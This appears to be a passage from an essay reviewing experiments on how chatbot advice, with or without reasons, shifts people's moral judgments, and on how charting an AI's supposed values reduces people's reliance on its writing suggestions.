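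In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot for advice on something else before it advised them about the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice at first. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People rated this version as much less trustworthy than the good version, but its advice about the dilemma changed their judgments about as much.

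The third study gave 663 people a recommendation to take the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The version without reasons restated the situation at similar length. Participants marked their judgment on a scale from −50, for the selfish option, to 50, for the unselfish one. The average fell from 25.3 to 16.9 when the advice came with good reasons or none, with no detectable difference between the two. Absurd reasons, such as the possibility that the laptop would feel underappreciated, moved judgments about 7 points toward the unselfish option. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) similarly found that advice on sacrificing one life to save five was no more persuasive when it included a short argument.

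Landes, Francis and Everett infer that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. If so, neither values nor traditions are likely to make people think harder. However, the reason for selling a laptop at a higher price is obvious, and the version without reasons also mentioned the higher price. An argument the daughter had never considered, such as Aquinas's view that changed circumstances can excuse someone from a promise, might affect her more. Participants who got good reasons were also more likely to say the advice had made them rethink their answer, though their answers moved no further.

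If a recommendation can change as many minds without reasons as with them, a designer can't judge headings by how many minds they change. Asking people a week later to explain their decision, or to work through a related dilemma without help, would be more informative.

### Telling people what an advisor values

A label may also affect how much people rely on an AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, on subjects such as a favorite food or holiday, with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, which covered social attitudes, trust, security and religion. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20%.

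Some participants saw the AI's values charted beside their own. Gao and colleagues had expected this comparison to work best, but only the simpler chart, which showed the AI's values alone, led people to write more distinctive texts. An advisor might therefore encourage the daughter to think for herself by stating its own leanings, without measuring hers. Naming a tradition might have the same effect, since "a Confucian view" implies that other views exist.

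The chart described the AI's suggestions poorly, though. The researchers had built it from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions, and most of the suggestions were neutral toward the values it showed. People relied less on the AI because of what they had read about it, even when the suggestion they were considering had nothing to do with those values. The daughter might likewise dismiss a good question about her promise because it was labeled "Confucianism" or "tradition".
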